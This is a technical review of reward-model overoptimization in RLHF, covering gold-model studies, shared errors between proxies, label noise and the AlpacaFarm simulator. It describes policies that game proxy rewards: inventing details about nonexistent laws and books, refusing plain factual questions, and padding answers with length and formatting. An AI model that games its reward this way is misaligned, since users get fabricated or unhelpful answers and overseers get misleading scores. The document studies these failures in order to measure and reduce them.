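Researchers attribute overoptimization largely to the policy moving outside the proxy's training distribution, but the policy may also move outside the gold model's. Raychev and colleagues trained their gold model on 21,000 pairs of human-written stories from Reddit, treating the story with more votes as the better one. It agreed with the votes on 79 percent of 1,000 held-out pairs. They then used it to compare stories that language models wrote after hundreds of optimization steps. They state that the 79 percent does not establish that its judgments of these later stories are reliable.

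Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) prove a related result in *Reward Bias Substitution*. An attempt to remove one bias from a reward model, such as a bias toward longer responses, may succeed, move the bias to another feature, or make the policy worse. All three outcomes can produce identical scores on a fixed set of test responses, even if the tester knows the true reward of each one, because the test responses are collected in advance and the effects appear in the responses that the optimized policy writes later. The theorem concerns fixes to a proxy, but the same reasoning applies to a gold model validated only on previously collected comparisons.

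An experiment by Lamparth and colleagues suggests that reward models good enough to serve as gold have weaknesses of their own. They optimized a policy against the 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2, one of the two gold models used by Wang, Du and colleagues, and added a penalty for long answers. Answers became shorter but more confident, and they were less accurate on open-ended trivia questions. Without the length penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their starting levels, so the reward model alone did not cause the damage, but it did not prevent it either.

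Lamparth and colleagues recommend testing on the outputs of optimized policies and tracking several features at once. For a gold model, that would mean having people compare responses from late in the optimization, which brings back some of the expense the gold model was supposed to avoid. A few hundred such comparisons would still cost much less than a curve based entirely on human ratings.

### Why the gold model is larger

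The usual reason for making the gold model much larger than the proxy is that human preferences are too complex for the proxy to capture, but the size ratios vary widely. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, the proxies are between a thousandth and a fifth of the gold model's size. Raychev and colleagues' largest proxy is almost half the size of their gold model.

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) requires the gold model to be stronger than the proxy. In its summarization experiments, an 8-billion-parameter gold model provides the labels and scores for policies and proxies of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. To meet the requirement for those of about 3 billion, the paper uses GPT-4.1 Nano instead. Because different gold models score the smaller and larger policies, a difference between their results could come from the change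 of gold model.

A gap in size is a fair model of human complexity when the proxy is too small to reproduce the gold model's choices, however many examples it sees. Researchers can test for this by adding data while keeping the proxy's size fixed. Wang, Du and colleagues did so with proxies of 1 to 1.7 billion parameters and gold models of 8 billion. Under best-of-64 sampling, the average capture index fell from 0.42 with 5,000 comparisons to 0.25 with 20,000 and 0.17 with 80,000. The added data removed sixty percent of the measured shortfall, and the index was still falling. In that range the experiment mostly simulated a shortage of labels, which is a real problem but a different one from human complexity.

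Parameter count is a poor guide to capability. Wang, Du and colleagues built one proxy on a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model and another on a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. With 3,000 comparisons, the Qwen proxy predicted the gold models' choices about as well as the Llama proxy did with 20,000. The two models differ only modestly in size, so much of the advantage probably comes from pretraining.

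The size ratio also determines how much of the total error the experiment can measure. In the Gaussian example, the measurable part is the proxy's own error, which makes up two thirds of the total error variance. With the same shared error, this share rises to 89 percent for a much weaker proxy, whose own-error variance is 2, and falls to 17 percent for a strong proxy, whose own-error variance is 0.05. Gold-model studies are therefore most informative about weak proxies, and they can compare several small proxies fairly well. Developers who use the best reward model they can afford are closer to the strong-proxy case, where most of the remaining error may be shared with the gold model.

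Making the gold model larger cannot capture some kinds of complexity in human preferences. Two people may want different answers to the same question, and one person may change their mind after acting on the advice. The gold model and the proxy, whatever their size, score only the text of the prompt and response, which doesn't include this information. The gold model's scores are complex in the sense that a smaller network has trouble copying them, but with enough data and parameters the copy can become nearly exact. Nobody has shown that human preferences can be copied this closely, so a trend that ends with the proxy matching the gold model is weak evidence that a proxy of that size would match people.

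## Errors that the gold model and the proxy share

A proxy trained on a gold model's labels can copy the gold model's mistakes. Two reward models can also make the same mistakes when neither learns from the other. They may start from the same pretrained language model, or from models pretrained on much the same text, and they may be trained on the same human comparisons. Even if researchers collect a separate set of comparisons for each model, the people making them may share habits, such as preferring longer answers, lists or a confident tone.

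*Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (Gleave and Irving, 2022) mentions a case from 2019 in which Ziegler and colleagues collected 60,000 comparisons of article summaries, and the model they trained with them learned to copy each article's opening sentences. Ziegler and colleagues blamed labelers who were short of time and took copying as a quick sign of accuracy. A gold model and a proxy trained on separate halves of those comparisons would probably both have rewarded copying, and a gold-model experiment would have counted it as good summarizing.

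In Gao and colleagues' 2022 experiment, the gold model and the proxies could share errors in all of these ways. They shared GPT-3 pretraining, and the proxies could learn from the gold model's labels any tendency it had picked up from human labelers.

Later designs removed some sources of shared error. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which Bai and colleagues split their human comparisons into two sets, trained a reward model on each, optimized a policy against one model and scored it with the other. The two models had no comparisons in common, but both started from language models with the same pretraining data, so the experiment may have understated overoptimization. More recently, Wang, Du and colleagues used two existing reward models as gold models, one built on a Qwen model and one on a Llama model, and included proxies from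 a third family, OLMo. This weakens the connection through pretraining, but the gold models still labelled all of the proxies' data.

### Reward models with the same starting point

In March 2022, Gleave and Irving gave early evidence that starting from the same pretrained model limits how well disagreement between reward models reveals their errors. They copied one pretrained language model several times, gave each copy a new random final layer, and fine-tuned each on a different random half of the same human comparisons. They hoped the copies would disagree where they were likely to be wrong, so that researchers could pay people to label only those cases. But when they used disagreement to choose 4,096 comparisons for training, the resulting models were no more accurate than models trained on randomly chosen comparisons.

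To test whether disagreement among copies of a reward model predicts error, Gleave and Irving trained a reward model on all of the human data and treated its predictions as the truth, effectively making it a gold model. The copies disagreed somewhat more where their predictions differed from the gold model's, but the rank correlation between disagreement and error was only 0.25 with three copies and 0.36 with 42. At best, disagreement explained 13 percent of the variation in error. Gleave and Irving suspected that the copies were too alike because they all came from one model, though they did not fine-tune different pretrained models to check. This test doesn't count mistakes that the copies share with the gold model as errors, so the correlation with real error may be even weaker.

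Reward models fine-tuned from the same pretrained model still differ somewhat. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) fine-tuned ten reward models from one 2-billion-parameter Gemma model on the same data, and their scores for the same answers had variances between 3 and 14. These variances may exaggerate the disagreement, because two models can rank the answers to a question identically even if one scores every answer higher by the same amount.

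Eisenstein and colleagues ran the test that Gleave and Irving had not run. They pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters). Models of the same size differed only in the random seed, which determined their initial parameters and which sample of a large web corpus they were trained on. For each of three tasks, they then fine-tuned every model five times with different seeds, producing 25 reward models per task and size. Two tasks used human comparisons, one of Reddit summaries and the other of assistant answers. The third used labels for whether a summary agrees with its source.

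The 25 models had similar accuracy on ordinary held-out data, with a standard deviation of at most 1.2 percentage points. Differences appeared under optimization, when one reward model picked the best of n answers and the others scored its pick. The table shows the share of the selecting model's gain that did not appear in another reward model's scores. This share is the capture index with a sibling reward model in place of the gold model, calculated from the paper's average scores.

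| Size of the reward models | Summaries, best of 64: scorer from the same pretrained model | Summaries, best of 64: scorer from another pretraining seed | Assistant answers, best of 32: same pretrained model | Assistant answers, best of 32: another pretraining seed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 220 million | 6% | 20% | 8% | 22% |
| 770 million | 8% | 26% | 10% | 21% |
| 3 billion | 11% | 24% | 11% | 19% |

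A scorer with the same pretraining as the proxy detected between about a quarter and three fifths of the shortfall that a scorer pretrained from a different seed detected. The two kinds of scorer differed only in pretraining, and had the same architecture, fine-tuning recipe and human comparisons. Even the shortfall detected by the different-seed scorers is probably an underestimate, because models from different seeds still have those three things in common.

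When choosing among 64 summaries, two 3-billion-parameter reward models picked the same one 43 percent of the time if they came from the same pretrained model and 26 percent of the time if they were pretrained with different seeds. Random choices would match less than 2 percent of the time. During reinforcement learning on summarization, the reward models' rankings of the policy's outputs agreed less and less, particularly when the KL penalty was weak and the models had different pretraining seeds.

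Ensembles of five reward models were more useful when their members had different pretraining seeds. According to a larger T5 reward model, best-of-64 summaries chosen by the average score of such an ensemble beat the starting policy's summaries 90.0 percent of the time, compared with 87.3 percent for ensembles that varied only the fine-tuning seed and 85.3 percent for single models. The gain is modest, and the larger model had been trained on the same comparisons as the models it was used to evaluate.

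### Habits that a new seed did not remove

Some errors appeared in every member of an ensemble, regardless of seed. In the assistant task, about 8 percent of the answers in the human comparisons were lists. After reinforcement learning, lists made up about half of the answers for three of the five individual reward models and for the ensemble. Under the ensemble, summaries doubled in length, as did the longest passage they shared with the source. When the reward model measured factual agreement with the source, summaries became shorter and dropped numbers, presumably because a summary with fewer claims has fewer chances to be wrong.

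The shared errors in length and copying are consistent with the models learning human habits from the labels. The summaries that labelers preferred were slightly longer than the ones they rejected and copied slightly more, and optimization made these small differences large. This explains lists less well, since they were about as common among rejected answers as among preferred ones. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that the models extrapolate in the same way once the policy has moved far from the training data, where ensembles tend to underestimate uncertainty. They did not establish why the models all extrapolate towards lists. The cause could be the shared web text, the shared architecture, or some feature that lists share with good answers.

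Shared training data also affected the evaluation. The main scorer, the larger T5 model, was trained on the same comparisons as the proxies, and Eisenstein and colleagues worried that its errors might match theirs. They therefore repeated the evaluation for the 3-billion-parameter proxies with PaLM-2, a Google language model that had not been trained on the comparisons, prompting it to choose the better of two responses. On summaries, the T5 scorer's average score for policies trained against a single proxy rose each time the KL penalty was weakened, from −0.74 at the strongest setting to 1.73 at the weakest, but the PaLM-2 win rate fell as the policies moved further from their starting point.

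The T5 scorer could still detect errors that it did not share with the proxy. With the 220-million-parameter proxies on the assistant task, its average score dropped from 1.43 to −0.35 as the penalty weakened, a clear case of overoptimization. It seems to have detected the problem with the weak proxies but missed much of what went wrong with the strong ones, as expected if shared errors make up more of a strong proxy's total error. PaLM-2 may also be biased toward certain lengths or styles, so some of the disagreement may come from PaLM-2's errors.

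### Values inherited from the pretrained model

A new model family changes much more than a new seed, which changes a model's initial parameters and its sample of text. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) measured how much of the family's influence remains after preference training. They studied ten reward models from the leaderboard of RewardBench, a public benchmark, four built on Google's Gemma 2 and six on Meta's Llama 3.

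Each reward model scored single words as answers to 54 questions, such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Half of the questions asked for the worst thing. The words came from dictionaries that psychologists use to measure two broad dimensions of human values: agency, which covers individual goals ("freedom", "success", "ability"), and communion, which covers relationships ("love", "family", "friendship").

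The Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and communion words lower. The pattern reversed for the worst thing. The differences were about 0.4 standard deviations, a medium-sized effect. The ten highest-scoring answers included on average five communion words and no agency words for the Gemma-based models, and 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words for the Llama-based models. One developer used the same preference data for both families, and the top answer was a variation of "Love" with Gemma and "Freedom" with Llama.

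Christian and colleagues found the same split in the probabilities that the underlying language models gave to the words, both before and after instruction tuning, so the difference predates preference training. They also compared every Llama 3 model from 1 to 70 billion parameters with every Gemma 2 model from 2 to 27 billion. In all 21 pairings, Llama leaned towards "Freedom" and Gemma towards "Love", and the gap generally grew with model size. This complicates gold-model studies, which usually try to make the gold model more trustworthy than the proxy by making it larger. A larger model from the same family would probably lean the same way, perhaps more strongly.

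Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, using identical data and settings. On about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two narrowed early, levelled off about a third of the way through training, and never closed. Runs with 13,000 to 106,000 comparisons from another dataset showed that the amount of data mattered more than its source, and that mitigating the difference took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more. Even 100,000 comparisons were not enough for a reward model built on Qwen, which leaned towards communion more strongly than Gemma and remained different from both other families. A pair of reward models by other researchers still showed a large gap after more than 630,000 comparisons, although their training method deliberately preserved the original language model's abilities and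 may have preserved its values too.

Gao and colleagues trained their proxies on 90,000 comparisons, and Wang, Du and colleagues used at most 80,000. A proxy trained on that many comparisons could easily keep some of its model family's biases. If the gold model comes from the same family, it shares those biases and the experiment cannot reveal them. If the gold model comes from another family, the proxy-gold gap will reflect some of the proxy's biases, but also some of the gold model's own.

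The study measured inherited values but did not determine which of them are errors. Christian and colleagues did not compare the rankings with those of a representative group of people, who might agree with either family. The answers were also single words, whereas policies usually write paragraphs. They cite earlier work that found similar patterns in longer answers, but they call that evidence preliminary.

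### Kinship between the policy and the proxy

Wang, Du and colleagues asked whether a policy can exploit a proxy more easily when both come from the same family. They used small open models from three families, Qwen3 (1.7 billion parameters), Llama 3.2 and OLMo 2 (about 1 billion each). Policies from each family wrote two answers to each of 20,000 prompts. The gold models scored all six answers to each prompt, and pairs with clearly different scores became about 111,500 training comparisons. Every proxy learned from this same pool, so no proxy had seen more of its own family's writing than of the others'.

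The gold score was the average of two reward models from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, built on Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. Their scores correlated at 0.925 on the unoptimized policies' responses, and they gave the same response the higher score in 91.4 percent of pairs. Two Gemma 4 models, prompted as judges, agreed with the gold score on 85.4 and 86.4 percent of 444 pairs. Claude Haiku 5.5 agreed on 87.0 percent of the pairs it decided. On many other pairs, it contradicted itself when the researchers swapped the order of the two responses. If those pairs count as half agreement, its agreement rate falls to about 79 percent.

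These checks make it unlikely that the gold score reflects only a quirk of one model family. They are weaker evidence about errors that many language models share, and no person judged any of the pairs. The two gold models also agreed with each other more than either judge agreed with them. This could be because they share training data, or because both are trained reward models while the judges are general-purpose models following a prompt.

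Relative to the gold score, proxies overrated answers from policies in their own model family by 0.10 to 0.17 standard deviations more than proxies from other families did. This small gap was already present with a single draw and hardly changed with best-of-256 sampling. It arose partly because proxies overrated answers to which their own base model assigned high probability. With gold scores held equal, an average gap of 0.06 remained, ranging from 0.11 for Llama to −0.05 for OLMo.

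The premium did not make proxies easier to exploit. Under best-of-n, the capture index for same-family pairs differed from that for cross-family pairs by at most 2.7 percentage points, and by 0.6 points when the researchers matched the proxies for accuracy. Increasing the training data from 5,000 to 80,000 comparisons had a far larger effect, lowering the average index by 25 points.

The evidence from reinforcement learning is weaker. At a KL distance of 4 nats, the same-family effect on the capture index was 0.002, with a 95 percent interval from −0.100 to 0.101. These data are consistent with an effect of several percentage points in either direction, which would be larger than any effect found with best-of-n.

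This can be consistent with the seed experiment of Eisenstein and colleagues, where shared pretraining mattered a great deal, because the two studies varied different relationships. Eisenstein and colleagues compared the reward model that selected the answers with the one that scored them, which correspond to a proxy and a gold model. Wang, Du and colleagues compared the policy with the proxy. Even if a policy can't exploit its relationship with the proxy, the proxy and the gold model can still overrate the same answers.

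Wang, Du and colleagues did not test that second possibility, and their design makes it hard to examine with their data. The same two gold models labelled the comparisons for every proxy and scored every policy. Both belong to a series that its developers describe as a project to scale up the curation of preference data, so they were probably trained on much the same comparisons, though Wang, Du and colleagues don't say. The reinforcement learning runs used only Qwen and Llama proxies, so one of the two gold models was always a larger relative of the proxy. OLMo proxies, which have no relative among the gold models, appeared only in the best-of-n experiments.

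Two of their checks bear on the question indirectly. Each proxy correlated about equally with both gold models, within 0.03, so a Qwen proxy was not noticeably closer to the Qwen gold model. However, every proxy was trained on the average of the two gold models' scores, which would pull it towards both. The Qwen gold model also showed a small bias towards its own family, rating Qwen answers about 0.05 standard deviations higher than the Llama gold model did. The Llama gold model showed no such preference for Llama answers.

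A direct test would be to train proxies from several families on human comparisons, optimize a policy against each one, and score the results with two gold models, one related to the proxy and one unrelated. If the shortfall were smaller under the related gold model, the difference would be a low estimate of the shortfall that shared pretraining hides, because it would miss errors common to all the families. Only human raters could reveal those errors.

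### Errors that the gold models did catch

The gold models of Wang, Du and colleagues did not share all of the proxies' errors. The clearest cases come from questions whose right answers were known in advance, so the gold scores could be checked against those answers.

In one probe, the researchers asked the policies about 300 studies, laws, novels, prizes, towns and companies that do not exist. One question was "What were the key provisions of the Mazzarstead Seed Sovereignty Act of 2014?" An honest answer would be that the policy cannot verify the item. A Gemma 4 judge classified the answers, and a manual check of 50 labels from this probe and another found one borderline case.

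Before optimization, the Qwen policy invented details in 83 percent of its answers and the Llama policy in 95 percent. The Qwen proxy scored invented details 0.46 to 0.73 standard deviations above honest uncertainty, and the policies trained against it invented details in 97 to 100 percent of their answers. On answers from the unoptimized policies, the gold score for invented details was 0.80 to 1.12 standard deviations below the score for honest uncertainty. The proxies had learned from the gold models' labels, but the training prompts rarely included unanswerable questions, so the proxies had little opportunity to learn to score honest uncertainty above invented details.

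In the other probe, described earlier, the user suggested a wrong answer to a factual question. The gold models penalized agreement, but the proxies did not. Reinforcement learning did not make the policies more likely to adopt wrong suggestions. Among answers that chose either the right or the wrong option, the shift towards the suggested one stayed within 0.09 of its starting value. The proxies did not reward agreement either, so the policies gained nothing from agreeing more often.

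The Llama proxy had a different weakness. Policies trained against it stopped answering plain factual questions and instead explained how to look up the answer. The Llama policy answered 35 percent of the questions correctly before training. Afterwards it answered 2 percent correctly and left 98 percent unanswered. Yet the average gold score on ordinary prompts rose during those runs, by about a third as much as the proxy score. The failure showed up only in a targeted probe, presumably because such questions were too rare among the ordinary prompts to pull down the average.

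The gold models and proxies also scored formatting and length differently. Wang, Du and colleagues removed one feature at a time from the trained policies' final answers, leaving the rest unchanged. Formatting accounted for 35 percent of the growth in the proxy-gold gap when a Qwen policy trained against a Qwen proxy, 8 percent when a Llama policy trained against the same proxy, and at most 4 percent with the Llama proxy. Length was associated with 14 to 30 percent, but that estimate is a correlation and overlaps with formatting. In one combination of policy and proxy, the average answer grew from 218 to 847 tokens.

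Formatting is also a problem outside small experimental models. In three public series of 7- and 8-billion-parameter models, Tulu 3, OLMo 2 and OLMo 3, the share of heavily formatted answers rose by 15 to 24 percentage points during preference training. It hardly changed in the next stage, which used checkable rewards instead of a reward model.

But these percentages leave out any bias towards formatting that the gold models share with the proxies. For example, in most combinations the gold models scored closing summaries more favourably than the proxies did, so by the gold standard the proxies undervalued them. Some readers like closing summaries and others consider them padding, but they count as quality in the experiment because the gold models score them that way.

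### Removing one bias at a time

An obvious response to a known shared bias is to correct for it, for example by subtracting a length penalty from the proxy's score. In the experiment described earlier, Lamparth and colleagues subtracted 4 or 8 points per hundred tokens while training a 3-billion-parameter Llama model for 600 steps with four random seeds. The answers became shorter but also more confident and less accurate. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change, so a multiple-choice benchmark would not have shown the damage to open-ended answers.

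A correction for one feature can affect another because features of an answer are correlated. Suppose that all the features are normally distributed among the starting policy's answers. The exact solution of the KL-penalized problem then moves the average of feature j by

(1/β) · Σᵢ wᵢ · Cov(i, j)

where wᵢ is the weight of feature i in the reward, Cov(i, j) is the covariance of the two features, and β is the price of moving away from the starting policy. Take two features, length and confidence, each with variance 1, and set β to 1. Give them a covariance of −0.5, on the invented but plausible assumption that hedging takes words. If the reward model puts a weight of 0.2 on length and 0.1 on confidence, confidence moves by 0.1 − 0.5 × 0.2 = 0. Now subtract a penalty of 1 per unit of length, which makes the weight on length −0.8. Length falls, and confidence rises by 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.5,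 although nobody changed its weight.

These numbers reproduce the pattern that Lamparth and colleagues observed, in which confidence stayed at its starting level without the penalty and rose when the penalty was applied. They don't prove that the same mechanism produced that result, but the example shows that the weight on length can hide the bias towards confidence until the correction is applied.

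Lamparth and colleagues also reviewed 30 published methods for reducing biases in preference learning. None of the papers reported enough evidence to show that its method had removed a bias without moving it elsewhere or overcorrecting. Lamparth and colleagues advise testing corrections on optimized policies, using at least two different starting policies.

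## Exact labels, noisy labels and simulated annotators

Gold models differ from people in their preferences, and they are also more consistent. A gold model gives the same answer the same score every time, and the 2022 experiment always labeled the higher-scoring answer as preferred, even when the two scores were almost equal. Human labelers agree on only about 60 to 75 percent of pairs, according to the earlier studies cited in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. Several later experiments therefore add noise to the gold labels, usually by reversing a random quarter of them.

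The main argument for adding errors to labels comes from *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023), where simulated experiments showed overoptimization only when the labels were noisy. This is hard to reconcile with the 2022 experiment in which Gao and colleagues found overoptimization with exact labels.

### What a random flip costs

Suppose that careful judges would prefer answer A to answer B with probability p, and that a random error then reverses the label with probability e. The recorded label favours A with probability

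q = (1 − e)p + e(1 − p) = e + (1 − 2e)p

With an error rate of e = 0.25, a 90 percent preference becomes 70 percent, a 10 percent preference becomes 30 percent, and an even split stays even. As long as e is below one half, the noisy preference is above 50 percent exactly when the original preference is, so the errors never change which answer wins on average. With enough labels, a reward model can still learn the right ranking.

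Label noise can reverse the ranking if errors are more common in one direction than the other. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) uses a formula with a separate error rate for each direction. Suppose that labelers wrongly choose the longer answer 30 percent of the time, but wrongly choose the shorter one only 10 percent of the time. If careful judges would prefer the longer answer in 40 percent of cases, the labels favour it in 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 54 percent. Collecting more labels would make the reward model more likely to learn this wrong ranking.

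Symmetric errors instead increase the number of labels needed for a given precision. To recover p, a researcher estimates q and then undoes the compression, which divides the sampling error by 1 − 2e. Because sampling error shrinks with the square root of the number of labels, a noisy label on a near-even comparison carries (1 − 2e)² as much information as a clean one. At a 25 percent flip rate this is a quarter, so the researcher needs about four times as many labels. Lopsided comparisons need even more, because their noisy labels also vary more than clean ones. For a true preference of 90 percent, the researcher needs about nine times as many.

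Reversing a random quarter of the labels has the same effect as replacing a random half of them with coin tosses. If the researcher knew which labels were coin tosses, they could discard them and keep half the data. Because the researcher doesn't know, the effective amount of data is halved again, to a quarter of the original.

The usual choice to flip 25 percent of labels rests partly on confusing how often annotators disagree with how often they err. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* justifies the figure by noting that human annotators often disagree about 25 percent of the time. But two labelers who each make independent errors at a rate of 25 percent disagree on 2 × 0.25 × 0.75 = 37.5 percent of pairs. A disagreement rate of 25 percent corresponds to an error rate of about 15 percent. On this simple model, the human range of 60 to 75 percent agreement implies error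 rates between 15 and 28 percent, so flipping 25 percent of labels is near the noisy end.

Reward models tolerate a lot of random label error when tested on a fixed set of comparisons. In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024), accuracy held up until 30 to 40 percent of the training labels were wrong. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) made half the labels arbitrary, and the reward model still scored 75.7 percent on the RewardBench benchmark and 62.9 percent on RM-Bench. With entirely random labels it scored 53.2 and 45.2 percent.

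Such tests may miss damage that appears under optimization. When *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* added 15 percent noise to the proxies' labels, the gold score fell for every training method tested. Validation loss can also mislead. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, five noise-free proxies of the same size differed only in their random seeds. The one with the highest validation loss did not lead to overoptimization, while others with lower losses did.

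### Why human disagreement is not a random flip

Random flips affect obvious comparisons as often as close ones, but people rarely get the obvious ones wrong. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a labeler errs 45 percent of the time when the better answer scores 0.2 points higher, and 2 percent of the time when it scores four points higher. *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (2025) analyses both noise with a constant flip rate and noise whose flip rate rises as the two options get harder to tell apart.

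A proxy trained on uniformly flipped labels may be easier to exploit than one trained on human labels with the same overall rate of agreement. A heavily optimized policy may write answers that almost any reader would reject, and the proxy needs firm evidence against such answers to score them low. Uniform flips weaken that evidence because they label a plainly bad answer as the winner a quarter of the time.

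*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) examined errors in a real preference dataset. The 20 percent of pairs with the lowest measured preference strength made the reward model worse, and reversing their labels improved it, so many of those labels were probably wrong. The result does not show how the errors arose, because random flips would also produce wrong labels that could be identified afterwards with a reward model.

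People also disagree because they want different things. *Who and What?* (2026), a study of how people label text for content moderation, concludes that variation depends largely on how particular individuals react to particular items. Someone who dislikes bulleted lists will reject the same list again next week, whereas a randomly flipped label may change. A reward model trained on pooled labels from people who like lists and people who dislike them learns an average preference that may fit neither group.

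Labelers can also make the same mistake. *AltRA-Test* (2026), a statistical test for deciding whether a language model can replace human annotators, includes simulations of personal bias, where each annotator favors certain labels, and of shared mistakes, where each item has a wrong label chosen in advance as a distractor. Adding more annotators would average out random errors and some personal biases, but not shared mistakes. Randomly flipping gold labels imitates only the random errors, which are the least harmful part of human disagreement.

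### AlpacaFarm and its thirteen annotators

Dubois and colleagues at Stanford wanted researchers to be able to develop training methods without paying people for every comparison. They fine-tuned LLaMA 7B, a 7-billion-parameter language model, on 10,000 demonstrations. The fine-tuned model then wrote two answers to each of 10,000 further instructions, and the group collected preferences between the answers from both people and language models.

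The human labels came from crowdworkers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. The researchers kept the 16 of 34 candidates who agreed with them more than 70 percent of the time, and later dropped one worker who agreed with GPT-4 only about half the time. Both steps made the human labels more consistent, and dropping that worker also made them slightly more like GPT-4's. About 18 percent of the choices rated one answer only "slightly better", but the researchers counted these as ordinary wins. The labels cost about $3,000, and each later human evaluation of a model cost $242.

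The simulated annotators were 13 prompts for OpenAI models, five for GPT-4, four for ChatGPT and four for the older Davinci003. The prompts differed in format and examples, and two told GPT-4 to prefer long or short answers. For training, the researchers drew a label from this pool and then flipped it with 25 percent probability. For evaluation, they used the same pool without flips. Most of the disagreement within the pool came from the choice of underlying model, so it partly reflects differences in skill rather than taste.

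Without flips, the pool agreed with the majority vote of three crowdworkers on 65 percent of pairs, and a fourth, held-out person agreed with it on 66 percent. The best single GPT-4 prompt reached 68 percent. The pool was therefore about as accurate as one crowdworker, but not necessarily close to the best possible, because the vote of three people is itself noisy. If people were equally likely to err on every pair, a 66 percent agreement rate would imply that each person errs on about 26 percent of pairs and the majority of three on 17 percent. A perfect annotator would then agree with the majority on 83 percent of pairs.

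The simulated annotators also shared some biases with people. Crowdworkers preferred the longer answer in 62 percent of comparisons, and the simulated pool did so in 64 percent. For answers containing lists, the figures were 69 and 63 percent. Only the models tended to favour the first answer shown and answers written by the same model as the annotator. The researchers randomized the order of the answers to control for the first of these biases.

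The main test of the simulator used two complete pipelines. Simulated annotators labelled the training data and judged the results in one, and people did both in the other. The judges compared each trained model's answers with Davinci003's, and the table gives the win rates for the models the researchers trained.

| Method | Simulated pipeline | Human pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 46.8% | 55.1% |
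| Best-of-1024 | 45.0% | 50.7% |
| Expert iteration (fine-tuning on the policy's own best-of-n answers) | 41.9% | 45.7% |
| Supervised training on 52,000 demonstrations, no preferences | 39.2% | 40.7% |
| Starting policy, 10,000 demonstrations | 36.7% | 44.3% |
| Further fine-tuning on the preferred answers | 36.6% | 37.9% |

Across all the systems compared, the rankings from the two pipelines had a correlation of 0.98. That figure includes models from outside the project, whose human win rates ranged so widely, from 6.5 percent for the raw LLaMA model to 69.8 percent for GPT-4, that any reasonable judge would order most of them correctly. Without the outside models the correlation was 0.94, the value given by the six rows above, where the two supervised models swap places.

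Fewer than one in a hundred random orderings of six systems would match this closely. But the comparison has only six points, and some neighbouring systems differ by less than the standard errors of about 1.7 percentage points. The researchers also used the simulator to choose the ranges of settings to try with human labels, so the two pipelines were not fully independent. The test gives good support for using simulated annotators to choose between training methods, but weaker evidence about how far to optimise with any one method.

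### Overoptimization with people, with noise and with GPT-4

To study that, Dubois and colleagues trained policies to different degrees with PPO, best-of-n and expert iteration, and plotted their win rates against the proxy's average reward. With human labels and human judges, win rates rose and then fell. The pattern was the same when the noisy pool provided the labels and the pool without flips judged the outputs. When a single GPT-4 prompt was used for both labelling and judging, win rates kept rising, and best-of-1024 looked much better than PPO, the reverse of the human result.

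The researchers attributed the difference to variability, measured as how often a fresh label differed from the majority of three others. The rate was 0.35 for people, 0.26 for the simulated pool, 0.43 for the pool with flips, and 0.1 for the single GPT-4 prompt. They argued that a proxy can easily learn GPT-4's consistent preferences, while noisy labels produce a worse proxy that optimization soon exploits.

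However, both the labeller and the judge differ across the three plots. The GPT-4 plot has the same design as a gold-model study, so its steady rise could mean either that clean labels produced a good proxy or that the judge shared the proxy's errors.

In an ablation in the paper's appendix, the researchers trained proxies on labels from the GPT-4 prompt and from the pool, with and without flips, and ran best-of-n against each. Win rates declined at high n only for the two proxies trained on flipped labels. Without flips, using 13 annotators instead of one made little difference, but the decline was strongest with both 13 annotators and flips. The paper describes the judge only as the simulated win rate, so it was presumably the same pool throughout. If so, random noise causes most of the overoptimization that appears inside the simulator.

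The researchers tried flip rates of 0, 17.5, 25 and 35 percent, and chose 25 percent because it was the lowest rate that produced overoptimization. The simulated and human curves agree partly because of this choice, so their agreement does not show that noise causes the decline with human labels.

The reported variability figures suggest that flipping 25 percent of the labels was too much to match human noise. If errors in the pool were uniform, a variability of 0.26 would correspond to an error rate of 20 percent. Flipping a quarter of those labels would raise the error rate to 35 percent, which predicts the measured variability of 0.43. By the same calculation, flipping about 11 percent would have matched the human variability of 0.35. Flipping 17.5 percent would have given a variability of 0.39, noisier than human labels, but that rate did not produce overoptimization in the ablation.

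The uniform model is crude, but the mismatch suggests that the human labels contained something besides random error that made the proxy exploitable. The cause could be preferences that are harder to learn, or systematic labeling habits that make a proxy inaccurate outside its training data.

Answer length also changed differently in the two pipelines. The starting policy's answers averaged 278 characters. With human labels, PPO answers averaged 683 characters after 40 steps, 624 after 80 and 496 after 200, becoming shorter as training went past its best point. With simulated labels, they grew from 638 characters after 20 steps to 863 after 80. Both win-rate curves fell, but the policies had apparently learned different bad habits. Part of the difference may come from the KL penalty, which was ten times stronger with human labels (0.02 against 0.002). The researchers attribute the need for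 different penalties to the different scale of the proxy's rewards. Label noise probably contributes to this difference in scale, because flipping a quarter of the labels limits the score gap a reward model can learn for any one pair to log 3, or about 1.1 points.

### Different labels, the same human judges

In one small comparison in the paper, crowdworkers were the judges for policies trained on each of three kinds of labels. They again compared the policies' answers with Davinci003's.

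| Policy | Human win rate |
|---|---|
| PPO, human labels | 55% |
| Best-of-16, human labels | 51% |
| PPO, single GPT-4 prompt | 50% |
| Starting policy | 44% |
| PPO, noisy simulated pool | 43% |

GPT-4's clean labels produced a policy that people liked better than the starting policy, so the rise in the GPT-4 plot was partly real. Human labels, though much noisier, produced a policy that people liked even more. The difference between 55 and 50 percent is about twice its standard error, so it could be smaller than it looks. If it is real, GPT-4's labels differed consistently from human preference in a way that evaluation by GPT-4 could not reveal.

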